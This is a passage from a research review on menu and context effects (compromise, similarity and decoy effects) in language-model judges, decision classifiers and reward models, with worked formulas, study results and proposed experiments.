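No one seems to have published a test of the compromise effect in judges or reward models, though one may have gone unnoticed. Even broad surveys of judge bias leave it out. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested nine biases on eight typed decision models and seven language-model judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but every test compared only two answers. All eight typed decision models changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, but the 2026 language-model judges hardly did, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a menu experiment.

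The experiment in which Tripathi and colleagues replaced the third answer comes closest to testing for a compromise effect, but its answers weren't ordered, so neither member of the pair became the middle one. A researcher could take four answers to each prompt from the same dataset, sort them by length and run the overlapping menus on the middle pair. This would be an easy first test, but the answers would also differ in quality and style. Rajput and colleagues added labels to Jev's menus, but these were topics and customer requests, which have no middle.

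There is more evidence about language models as choosers. Using prompts that elicit choice probabilities, Xie and colleagues found the compromise effect in several GPT models, although the maps of where each context effect occurs differed somewhat from human ones. The models were also sensitive to context when asked for suggestions or for lists of pros and cons, which is closer to the work of a judge that explains its verdict. This study did test menu dependence, but only its abstract is published, so we can't tell how well the researchers controlled for order. Valkanova and Yordanov saw a similar pattern in GPT-4's hiring decisions and a weaker one in GPT-3.5's. The menus of graded products in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* had only two items each, so no product could be the middle option.

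Another group of results concerns moderate options without testing whether the menu matters. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave people and 15 language models 307 moral dilemmas. Each had two opposed options, a compromise that kept something of both, and a fourth option that reframed the problem. The compromise was the most popular choice among people and most of the models. But its popularity among the models depended heavily on who had written it:

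| Who chose | Compromise written by a person | Compromise written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 70% |
| Average of all 15 models | 26% | 52% |

With four options, random choice would give each 25%, so the models showed almost no preference for compromises written by people. The two columns cover different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap, but people's choices barely differ between the columns. The models seem to have been responding to how GPT-5 writes, or to the quality of its proposals, more than to moderation itself.

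A compromise can win without showing a compromise effect, which requires an option to gain by becoming the middle one. Choi and colleagues also ran each dilemma with only the two opposed options, so the change in the odds between those two when the compromise is added would test IIA. To test for a compromise effect, the compromise would have to appear on both menus. One could offer it first with only one of the opposed options, where it is an extreme, and then with both, and see whether its odds against the first option rise.

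Graders may also avoid the ends of a scoring scale, which is called central-tendency bias. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude score 597 clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for dementia and other cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 to 5. The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved 5. Some of this is unavoidable, since any error on a drawing that deserves 0 has to be upward. But the models also gave too few 0s and 5s overall, while vision models trained for the task came close to the true distribution. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples from across the scale did not remove the bias.

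The models scored each drawing by itself, so this bias doesn't depend on the other options. It also can't make a middling answer outscore a better one, as long as the judge compresses all scores in the same way, but it can create ties. If a judge gives both an excellent answer and a good one a 4, a random tie-break picks the good one half the time, and over many prompts this can look like a preference for moderate answers. Not all judges drift towards the exact centre of the scale. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge of written answers favoured a score of 4.

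Some evidence even suggests that models prefer extremes. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better. They first measured how the models rated single acts, then combined the acts to describe people who had each done two things. All ten models favored a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong over a person with two minor virtues, even though the single-act ratings added up to nearly the same total. The average advantage was 35 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

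This is roughly the opposite of the preference for balance that Chernev found in people, and it may be limited to moral character. The models always compared two people, so as far as anyone knows, the advantage is a fixed preference, which would cancel out in an overlapping-menu test.

### When the middle answer is a reasonable choice

A positive shift in a judge's choices isn't necessarily an error, because the judge can learn something about the sensible range of answers from the menu. Zettelmeyer and co-authors proposed that buyers may learn from a shop's products in the same way.

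A judge might think B and C are equally likely to be the length the user wants, but also believe that whoever chose the menu was twice as likely to centre it on the right length as on the wrong one. It should then consider B twice as likely as C to be right when shown {A, B, C}, and C twice as likely as B when shown {B, C, D}. If it chooses in proportion to these probabilities, the shift is 2 × ln 2 = 1.39, larger than in the invented example. If the judge knew that a coin toss had decided the menu, the same reasoning would give a shift of zero.

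Whether the shift is reasonable depends on where the options came from. There is a good case for choosing the middle option when the options are numerical estimates. If three independent forecasts of a city's population are 2, 3 and 7 million, the middle one is a sensible estimate, and a different set of forecasts should change that estimate. The case is weaker for length or tone. The answers a grader compares usually come from a language model, so their range mostly reflects what that model tends to write. If the model tends to write too much, the middle answer will also be too long.

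An experimenter can separate inference from bias by stating the range in the prompt. For the four answers above, the prompt could say that suitable answers to this question have between 40 and 320 words, that the four candidates are spread evenly over this range, and that a coin toss decided whether to leave out the shortest or the longest. The judge then can't learn anything more about the right length from the menu, so the shift should disappear if it came only from inference and remain if the judge is biased towards the middle. Stating the range doesn't favour B over C, because both are equally far from its centre.

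Interpreting the result requires two more versions of the prompt. One replaces the statement with a neutral one of the same length, because any extra instruction might change the judge's behaviour. The other states a different range, such as 160 to 1,280 words, which should move the judge's preference towards C. If it doesn't, the statement isn't affecting the judge, and a shift that persists would not show whether the judge is biased. None of these prompts should include sample answers with scores, because *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that the score attached to a reference answer substantially affected the scores a judge gave.

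Suppose the shift is 1.02 with the neutral statement and 0.30 with the true range. The remaining 0.30 is hard to defend as an inference about length. The 0.72 drop is more ambiguous. In Simonson's battery experiment, people's choices shifted when the menu listed an extreme option that nobody could buy. A judge that reads about a 320-word answer might likewise compare the others with it, which would weaken a real bias along with the inference.

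A stricter version tells the judge what the user wants, such as an answer of about 110 words (roughly midway between B and C in proportional terms). The judge then has no reason to infer the right length from the options on offer, and the prompt mentions no extreme answers. If this instruction removes the shift, developers could also use it in everyday grading, at least for tasks where the right length is known.

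## Testing with near-copies of an answer

Graders often choose among nearly identical answers. Developers usually sample several candidates from one language model, as Yang and colleagues did with eight reports per query, and the samples tend to make the same points in slightly different words. Bakshi and colleagues call two samples from one model the closest near-copies there are. If adding a near-copy of answer B changes the odds of A over B, an answer's chance of winning depends partly on how often the model happened to write something like it.

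### Two predictions for an added copy

The red and blue buses pose the same problem as Debreu's two Beethoven recordings. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The city then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, so the car's share falls from a half to a third.

Elimination by aspects, a theory the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972, avoids this result. The chooser picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, and drops every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option is left. Suppose the commuter cares equally about privacy, which only the car offers, and a low fare, which both buses offer. The commuter takes the car if privacy comes up and chooses between the buses by colour if the fare does.

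| Rule | Car | Red bus | Blue bus | Odds of car over red bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | – | 1 |
| Luce's rule | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| Elimination by aspects | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 |

For answers A and B and a copy B′, an experimenter can measure two changes in log-odds:

pair shift = change in ln [P(A) / P(B)]

family shift = change in ln [P(A) / (P(B) + P(B′))]

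Luce's rule predicts a pair shift of 0 and a family shift of −ln 2 = −0.69. Elimination by aspects predicts a pair shift of +0.69 and a family shift of 0. Both predictions assume that B′ is exactly as attractive as B.

Neither Luce's rule nor elimination by aspects suits every use of a grader. Suppose a judge picks A over B 65% of the time, and the menu holds A and three copies of B. Under Luce's rule, A's share falls to 0.65 / (0.65 + 3 × 0.35) = 38%, so a weaker answer can win because it has more copies. Elimination by aspects keeps A at 65%, which a developer who wants the best answer should prefer. But suppose A and B are equally good and each answer's reward is its share of the choices. Luce's rule then gives all four answers 25%, while elimination by aspects gives A 50% and each copy of B 17%, so training would reward A for being unusual. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*,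 treat IIA as a requirement for automated decisions, but also accept that a near-duplicate may reasonably take its share mostly from the answer it duplicates.

### The Jev study

The most thorough test of these predictions is the preregistered study of Jev by Rajput and colleagues. The study tested a hosted classifier that labeled short texts, so it is not evidence about a judge of written answers.

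TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) lists its founders as Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. The study's three authors work at AltSlate Labs. None of them is a listed founder, and the paper mentions no tie to TypeSafe. Claude, a language model, helped with the design, analysis code and drafting, and a separate Claude reviewer recomputed the main numbers.

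It is unclear how closely Jev resembles a language-model judge. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), TypeSafe says that Jev is not a large language model but has not published its architecture or training data. The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions* reports speculation that TypeSafe built Jev on top of a large language model.

The study made 299,463 calls to Jev, at a cost of under $7 for the main run. Its 2,500 texts were customers' messages to a bank, requests to a digital assistant, and news stories. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev had found most likely in a separate run. Suppose a customer asks where a new bank card is, A is "card arrival" and B is "card delivery estimate". The researchers added one of five kinds of option:

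- a label from an unrelated subject, such as a news topic
- a random label from the same set
- the label most similar to A
- the label most similar to B
- a paraphrase of B, such as "when the card will be delivered"

They measured shifts on the 647 texts where Jev gave both A and B a probability of at least 5%. The results below cover the two sets of customer requests. They calculated the size of the shift from the squared excess, which removes noise but ignores direction. A positive average means that the shift was towards the correct label.

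| Added option | Typical size of shift | Average shift, option listed last | Average shift, option listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated label | 0.20 to 0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random label from the set | 0.20 to 0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Similar to A | 0.26 to 0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Similar to B | 0.24 to 0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.43 to 0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

Every kind of added option moved the odds, even the unrelated label, which received at most 0.1% of the probability. Most of these shifts went in different directions on different texts, so the averages are much smaller than the typical sizes. Replacing the option names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moving the label text into a description didn't reduce the effect.

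The label similar to B took probability from B, as a similarity effect predicts. An attraction effect in favour of B would have had the opposite sign, and the researchers reject it. But the label similar to A didn't take probability from A, as a similarity effect also predicts, and it even helped A when listed first. Jev may have become slightly more confident in the correct label whenever a similar option appeared, whichever label that option resembled. Taking half the difference between the two rows removes any push towards A that they share. The result is about +0.05 with the added option last and +0.04 with it first, so the similarity effect for merely related labels looks small, and listing the option first doesn't seem to strengthen it.

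A shift rarely changed Jev's answer. On the banking messages, adding a paraphrase changed the top choice 15% of the time and any other option 5% to 6%, compared with 1% for identical repeats. For texts where A and B were close, the rates rose to 31% and about 15%.

Teng and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different test. They tried ten irrelevant options on each question and counted how often at least one changed Jev's answer from one original option to another. This happened on 10.9% of questions, compared with 5.1% when they submitted identical copies of the question.

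### The paraphrase result

The paraphrase comes closest to the blue bus. Rajput and colleagues compared Jev's average probabilities with both predictions, using 547 of the customer requests:

| | A | B | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's rule | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

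The correct label kept nearly all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with B, rather than the half an equal split would give. The pair shift was +0.37 and the family shift was −0.11. Under the preregistered rules, Jev fits neither theory and lies between them.

How far between depends on the measure. The pair shift is 53% of the way from Luce's prediction to that of elimination by aspects, while the family shift is 84% of the way. The gap arises because both predictions assume a perfect copy. On any menu, the pair shift minus the family shift equals

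ln [(P(B) + P(B′)) / P(B)]

This would be 0.69 if B and its paraphrase split their share equally, but for Jev it is 0.37 + 0.11 = 0.48. The paraphrases were usually weaker labels than the originals, though they scored higher on a quarter of the texts. With a copy that weak, Luce's rule predicts a family shift of −0.48, and elimination by aspects predicts a pair shift of +0.48. On both measures, Jev is about three-quarters of the way from Luce's rule to elimination by aspects, so it treated a reworded label mostly, but not entirely, as the same option.

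### Longer lists of options

Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the menu to 255 options, the most that Jev allows, while keeping A and B in the first two places. They filled the other places either with unrelated labels or with labels from the same set, adding unrelated ones once the set ran out.

| Options on the menu | Shift, unrelated labels | Shift, same set | Accuracy, unrelated labels | Accuracy, same set |
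|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The shift grew with every doubling of the list. A shift of 1 can move a probability of 70% down to 46% or up to 86%, so a threshold a developer sets on a short list may not work on a long one. Accuracy changed much less, because most answers were not close. With 255 options and unrelated labels, the average shift was 0.31 against the correct label.

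*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) reports a related test on Laya, an open classifier of the same general kind. Each doubling of the number of options raised the log-odds of the correct label over a fixed rival by between 0.24 and 2.07. Both studies found that long lists distort the odds, but in opposite directions. Khan and colleagues didn't control how similar the added options were to either label, and language models wrote and labelled their texts, so a similarity effect is only one possible cause.

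### Scoring each option alone

The researchers nearly eliminated the distortion by asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option, such as whether the message is about card arrival. Even with 128 options, adding an option never changed the log ratio between two yes-probabilities by more than 0.02.

However, the option with the highest yes-probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's ordinary choice. With 128 options, the gap grew to 15.6 points (69.3% against 84.9%). Ties explain little of this, since they occurred in only 3.9% of calls. A more likely reason is that several labels can each deserve a "yes" when Jev considers them alone, and Jev is not asked which one fits best.

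Training may remove most of this loss in accuracy. Teng and colleagues fine-tuned two language models to score each option without seeing the others, but used a training objective that rewarded them for scoring the correct option above the rest. Accuracy was 79.5% with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% for versions that were trained on the same data but read the whole list. Reward models also learn from comparisons, so the 8.7-point loss is weak evidence against pointwise graders in general.

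Rajput and colleagues tested two comparison systems that clarify the role of the format: Kev-4B, which scores each option independently, and Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a language model whose prompt contained all the options. Both tests were exploratory. They covered only the close cases, so the accuracies below are lower than those above.

| System | Typical shift from one added option | Pair shift, paraphrase | Family shift, paraphrase | Accuracy, 2 options | Accuracy, 255 options with unrelated labels |
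|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01 to 0.03 | +0.01 | −0.56 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20 to 0.52 | +0.37 | −0.11 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70 to 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.43 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B follows Luce's rule almost exactly, which hurts it on long lists because every wrong label takes its own share of the probability. Qwen's average pair shift is also close to zero, but only because large shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, so reporting the average alone would wrongly suggest that Qwen satisfies IIA. Qwen was also barely better than guessing when it chose between two labels, so its instability is weak evidence of how a capable judge would behave.

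### Judges choosing among related answers

To test judges of written answers directly, Bakshi and colleagues had eight inexpensive language models answer 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The eight included two pairs that differed in version, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two pairs that differed in size, such as Qwen3 14B and 32B. Four judges saw two or three anonymous answers at a time and named the best with a single letter, making 138,400 judgements in total.

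Each main menu held answers from two sibling models, S1 and S2, and an outsider, T. The control menu replaced S2's answer with one from U, an unrelated model of similar strength. The test measured how the log-odds of choosing T over S1 changed when S2 took U's place. If S2 takes choices mainly from S1, these log-odds rise and the change is positive. Four sibling pairs, each with four outsiders, gave 16 comparisons per judge. The table shows the average changes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

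| Judge | Prompts pooled | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | +0.12 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 (−0.03 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.06) |
| Average | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

The pooled result looks like a consistent similarity effect. It was positive in 51 of the 64 comparisons and equally large when the researchers chose the placebo at random. They picked the matched placebos using scores from two of the judges, but the average effect was the same for the other two.

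However, pooling can create such a shift when siblings do well on the same prompts, as these did. Across prompts, the win rates of two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. Within prompts, the average shift was no longer distinguishable from zero, but GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 still showed a shift that would move an even split between T and S1 to 53% for T.

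Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a nested logit, a choice model in which related options share a group and compete more closely with each other than with outsiders. Competition was closer between siblings in seven of eight combinations of judge and relation, clearly so in five. The exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 judging models of different sizes, where the added sibling took more from the outsider. The nested logit gives each language model one score for all prompts, so the mixture of prompts may have affected these results too, and they don't settle whether the effect exists within a prompt.

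The within-prompt comparison also has weaknesses. Each judge saw each menu only three times per prompt, once in each rotation. A prompt adds nothing to the estimate if the judge never picked T or never picked S1, so the result depends on a limited number of close cases. The placebo matched S2's strength on average but not on each prompt, so careless choices could still have changed the odds.

### How far the two studies apply to graders

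Jev's shift of +0.36 for a paraphrase came from comparing menus within each text, so the fair comparison is with the judges' +0.03. Jev's shift was probably larger partly because a reworded label is a much closer copy than an answer from a sibling model, which may contain different facts or reach a different conclusion. The label study also lacked a placebo as strong as the paraphrase, but this is unlikely to explain its result, because careless choices move the odds towards even, and here the odds moved further in favour of the label Jev already preferred.

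The Jev study shows that a system can give sensible, accurate answers while the odds between two options depend on the rest of the list. This matters for listwise grading, but the sizes of the shifts apply only to short labels and one version of Jev. Developers use Jev as a judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) evaluated it on two benchmarks for graders, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that version 1.14 changed 11.4% of its verdicts on one of those benchmarks when two answers swapped places. Rajput and colleagues did not add a third answer to such comparisons.

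The experiment by Bakshi and colleagues is better evidence about graders because its judges compared real answers. The interval for the average within-prompt shift lies inside a margin of ±0.10, so a large similarity effect shared by all four judges is unlikely for answers from sibling models. But that average combines two judges with positive shifts and two with negative estimates, so a developer can't assume that similarity has no effect on a particular judge.

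### A test with samples from one model

Neither study used two samples from the same model, which are the most common near-copies in grading. To test these, an experimenter can draw about twenty answers to each prompt from one model and group them by content. For the blue-sky question, one group might explain how air molecules scatter light, and another might compare the midday sky with a sunset. The experimenter takes answers A and A′ from one group and B and B′ from the other, then has independent raters confirm that the answers in each pair contain the same facts and are equally good.

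As in the attraction test, each copy can then serve as a control for the other:

similarity = ½ × [L(A, B, B′) − L(A, B, A′)]

With perfect copies, Luce's rule predicts 0 and elimination by aspects predicts 0.69. Jev's results suggest that a general push towards A can be as large as the similarity effect, so cancelling any such push matters here. If the judge finds A and B about equally good on a prompt, the two added answers are also about equally strong on that prompt, which a placebo matched on average can't guarantee.

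The experimenter should also report how often the judge chooses B and how often it chooses B′, since an uneven split reduces the expected shift. An exact duplicate as B′ would make the split even once the order is balanced. But a judge might treat two identical answers as a mistake in the prompt, so the duplicate works better as an additional condition than as a replacement for the natural near-copy.

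## How context effects in labels enter a reward model

A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so adding a third answer can't change which of two others scores higher. But the people or judges who labelled its training data may have seen several answers at once. If being in the middle helped an answer win, the reward model can learn to give answers of that kind higher scores, and it will then favour them whatever they are compared with.

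### Labels from screens with several answers

PRISM is a public dataset of human ratings collected on screens of this kind. According to Bakshi and colleagues, 1,396 people wrote prompts, saw two to four answers from different language models on one screen, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

Bradley-Terry training uses pairs, so a developer with labels from screens that show several answers has to turn each screen into pairs. A full ranking of four answers gives six pairs. If only the favourite is known, the developer can count it as the winner against each of the others, as Bakshi and colleagues did in one analysis of PRISM. The training loss uses only a prompt, a winner and a loser, so the developer need not record what else was on the screen.

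There is a little evidence that the other answers on the screen affect the labels. Bakshi and colleagues compared screens with and without a sibling of a given model, as in their test of judges. When the sibling was another version of the same model, the log-odds of choosing an outsider over the given model rose by 0.17 (interval −0.06 to 0.39). The shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, at 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). There was almost no shift when the sibling was another size of the same model or a different model from the same lab. One clear result among several comparisons could be due to chance, and this analysis did not test whether the middle answer is chosen more often.

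Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often construct their preferences on the spot, especially on questions about values. They think training on such labels can still be defensible. An annotator who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. But the 75% depends on which contexts the annotator saw, and for a menu effect we can calculate how much this matters.

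### How a menu effect becomes a fixed bonus

Suppose being in the middle of the screen adds c to an answer's appeal. Let d = r(B) − r(C) be the log-odds of preferring B to C without this effect. The log-odds that the label favors B are then d + c when B is in the middle, d − c when C is, and d when neither is. The same holds for pairs taken from a full ranking if annotators build the ranking by repeatedly choosing from the remaining answers under Luce's rule, and the middle answer keeps the added c throughout.

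Among the screens that show both answers, let B be in the middle on a share q(B) and C on a share q(C). Once the developer has pooled the pairs, B's win rate is

P = q(B) F(d + c) + q(C) F(d − c) + [1 − q(B) − q(C)] F(d)

where F(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns log-odds into a probability. If c is small, F(d + c) is about F(d) + c F′(d), where F′ is the slope of F, and F(d − c) is about F(d) − c F′(d). Substituting these gives

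P ≈ F(d) + c [q(B) − q(C)] F′(d) ≈ F(d + c [q(B) − q(C)])

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write out the Bradley-Terry loss for labels pooled over many annotators. For a single pair, it is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the pooled win rate. The fitted scores s therefore satisfy

s(B) − s(C) ≈ r(B) − r(C) + c [q(B) − q(C)]

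The reward model has absorbed the menu effect as a fixed bonus, whose size depends on how often each answer was in the middle.

Suppose that, of the four graded answers about the blue sky, C is slightly better than B, with d = −0.2, and that c is 0.5, about the size of the penalty in the earlier invented example. If 80% of annotators saw {A, B, C} and 20% saw {B, C, D}, the fitted difference is −0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +0.10. The reward model therefore scores B above C, even though people who saw only B and C would prefer C 55% of the time. If the two menus had been equally common, the bonus would have cancelled and the model would have scored C higher.

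The approximation is good here, since the exact fitted difference is 0.104, but it gets worse as c grows. With c = 2 and two equally good answers, it gives a difference of 1.20, while the exact value is 0.99.

In ordinary data the menus are unlikely to balance out, because typical answers are in the middle more often than unusual ones. Suppose each screen shows three answers drawn at random from one language model, all about equally good but of different lengths. On every screen the middle answer has an advantage of c in two pairs, and each of the others has a disadvantage of c in one pair. An answer that is in the middle on a share m of its screens therefore has an average advantage per comparison of

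[2m − (1 − m)] c / 2 = (3m − 1) c / 2

When the answers are this close and the data cover all pairs equally, the fitted score, measured from the mean, equals this average. An answer of median length is in the middle 50% of the time and gets +0.25c, while the longest is never in the middle and gets −0.5c. With c = 0.5, their scores differ by 0.375, so the reward model would give the median answer a 59% chance of being preferred to the longest one, although people who saw only those two would have no preference.

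The reward model doesn't get the annotators' screen as input, so it can learn the bonus only if something in the text, such as length, predicts which answers were in the middle. If nothing does, the effect only adds noise to the labels.

To detect this bonus, researchers have to compare the reward model's preferences with those of people who saw only the pair, or train models on labels from different menus and compare their scores. Tests that add an option can't detect it, because the fitted scores don't change with the menu.

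The same formula covers other menu effects. If a near-copy on the same screen lowers an answer's score by 0.40, as PRISM suggests for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, and a near-copy appears on 30% of the screens the answer shares with a given rival, the answer's fitted score relative to that rival falls by about 0.12.

### How the mix of pairs changes the ranking

A third option can change what a reward model learns even when every annotator has fixed preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

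| Pair | People who prefer the first colour | People who prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and red | 3 | 2 |
| Blue and green | 3 | 2 |
| Red and green | 5 | 0 |

Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two, but red has seven wins in total, while blue has six and green has two. These totals are the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Red therefore wins under this rule, although a majority ranks blue first.

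A Bradley-Terry model ranks options in the same order as the Borda count if the data cover all pairs equally, a result that Maura-Rivero and colleagues credit to Siththaranjan and co-authors. This happens because training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. Red's easy wins over green therefore raise its score as much as wins over blue would. For these five people, the fitted model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

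Without green, the model would fit the 40% exactly and rank blue first. Green acts as a decoy for red, since everyone ranks green below red but only three people rank it below blue. Rath and colleagues proposed the same mechanism, a count of pairwise wins, to explain the attraction effect in people. Here, though, the effect arises when the model is fitted, and no person's preference between red and blue has changed.

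The ranking also depends on how often each pair appears. If the data contain more than twice as many red–blue comparisons as comparisons of each of the other pairs, blue comes first even with green included. A developer who adds many comparisons with weak answers could therefore change the order of the good answers.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the reversal with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They generated 2,048 synthetic comparisons from the five people's preferences, trained a reward model on them, and trained a copy of Gemma to name the colour with the highest reward. The trained copy almost always answered blue when the comparisons included only red and blue, and almost always red when they included all three colours.

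The prompt also changed between the two runs, because it listed only the colours on offer. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, although the arithmetic predicts the reversal from the labels alone. The experiment also used only one question with one-word answers, so it provides little evidence about how often such reversals happen in real preference data.

The example also explains why researchers disagree about whether this kind of training satisfies IIA. Luce's version requires the odds between two options to stay the same across menus, and a trained reward model satisfies it. The training process violates the version that the economist Kenneth Arrow used for voting, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two.

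A developer can distinguish this route from a menu effect by looking at the labels for one pair. In the colour example, 40% of people prefer red to blue whether or not green is in the dataset. With a menu effect, that percentage would depend on which other options were on the screen.

### Votes between similar models

Some departures from single scores appear even when people see only two answers. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. They allowed the log-odds between related models to differ from the score gap by a factor k:

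log-odds of i over j = k × (score of i − score of j)

In the Bradley-Terry model, k, which multiplies the predicted log-odds of a win, is 1 for every pair. Relative to unrelated models, k was 1.37 for versions of one model (1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. In one pair that differs in size, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%.

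A likely explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a comparison between them depends on the few details that differ. If the random influences on two answers have correlation ρ, the difference between the answers varies less than it would if they were uncorrelated, and k is 1/√(1 − ρ) relative to the uncorrelated case. A k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Consistent with this, votes were also more decisive between models whose answers had similar wording.

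The result for versions is less certain than the others. It comes from 17 pairs of models, and k falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes all tied votes instead of dropping them. A newer and much smaller set of votes gave a k of 1.24, but its interval included 1. The overall leaderboard hardly changes either way, because most votes compare unrelated models.

If the same thing happened in reward-model training, it would matter most for samples from the same language model, which are near-copies and are what GRPO compares. A reward model trained on both related and unrelated answers would then underestimate the gaps between these samples.

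This is still a hypothesis, because an Arena score summarizes a model's performance over many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Part of the Arena effect could come from combining different prompts and voters, and that part might not appear in a reward model.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, most of them summaries of Reddit posts. For two samples from the same model, k was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24). When they fitted the training and validation data separately, k was only 1.02 in the training data and 1.08 in the validation data, and both intervals included 1. Votes were also less decisive when two summaries were closer in meaning, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The researchers consider the test inconclusive.

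### Whether anyone would notice biased labels

Annotators may not notice when a label doesn't match their preference. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four of the trials, each person was shown the answer they had rejected on the next page, as if they had chosen it, and was asked to justify it. Participants failed to object to 91% of these 200 swaps.

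People who didn't mention the swap had not always accepted it. In 69 cases their written reason still fitted their original answer, compared with 42 where it fitted the swapped one. Most of the other reasons were too vague to classify. The swap also came after the choice, so the experiment can't show that the options on a screen change people's preferences. It does suggest that asking annotators to review their labels is a poor way to find a menu effect.

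Wu also trained reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 human comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for DeBERTa, a small text model. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the gap halved at 32.6%. Accuracy was much less sensitive to the reversed labels. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

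But random reversals are a poor model of a menu effect. They pull every win rate towards 50% but leave the better answer ahead, as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. A menu effect shifts labels in a consistent direction. In the earlier numerical example, it raised B's win rate from 45.0% to 52.6%, which reversed the model's preference with a net change in fewer than 8% of the labels. Reversing 8% of the labels at random would have left C ahead.

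A second experiment is closer to a menu effect, which mostly changes close calls. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels in the first case, and 23% in the second. But reversing every close call is a much larger change than a menu effect would make.

Test accuracy protects even less against a menu effect than against random errors. If the test labels come from the same kind of screen as the training labels, a model that has learned the bonus will predict them better than one that has not.

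### Models that can represent cycles or context

A larger reward model doesn't solve these problems if it still gives each answer one score. Dong and colleagues split the loss of a reward model into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the model distinguishes more features. The second comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, such as a cycle. This part can grow as the model distinguishes more features, because the model can then tell apart the answers that form the cycle. In their experiments with real preference data, the total loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

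Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid the second problem by giving each answer a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, answer i has two numbers, (aᵢ, bᵢ), and the log-odds of preferring i to j are

aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

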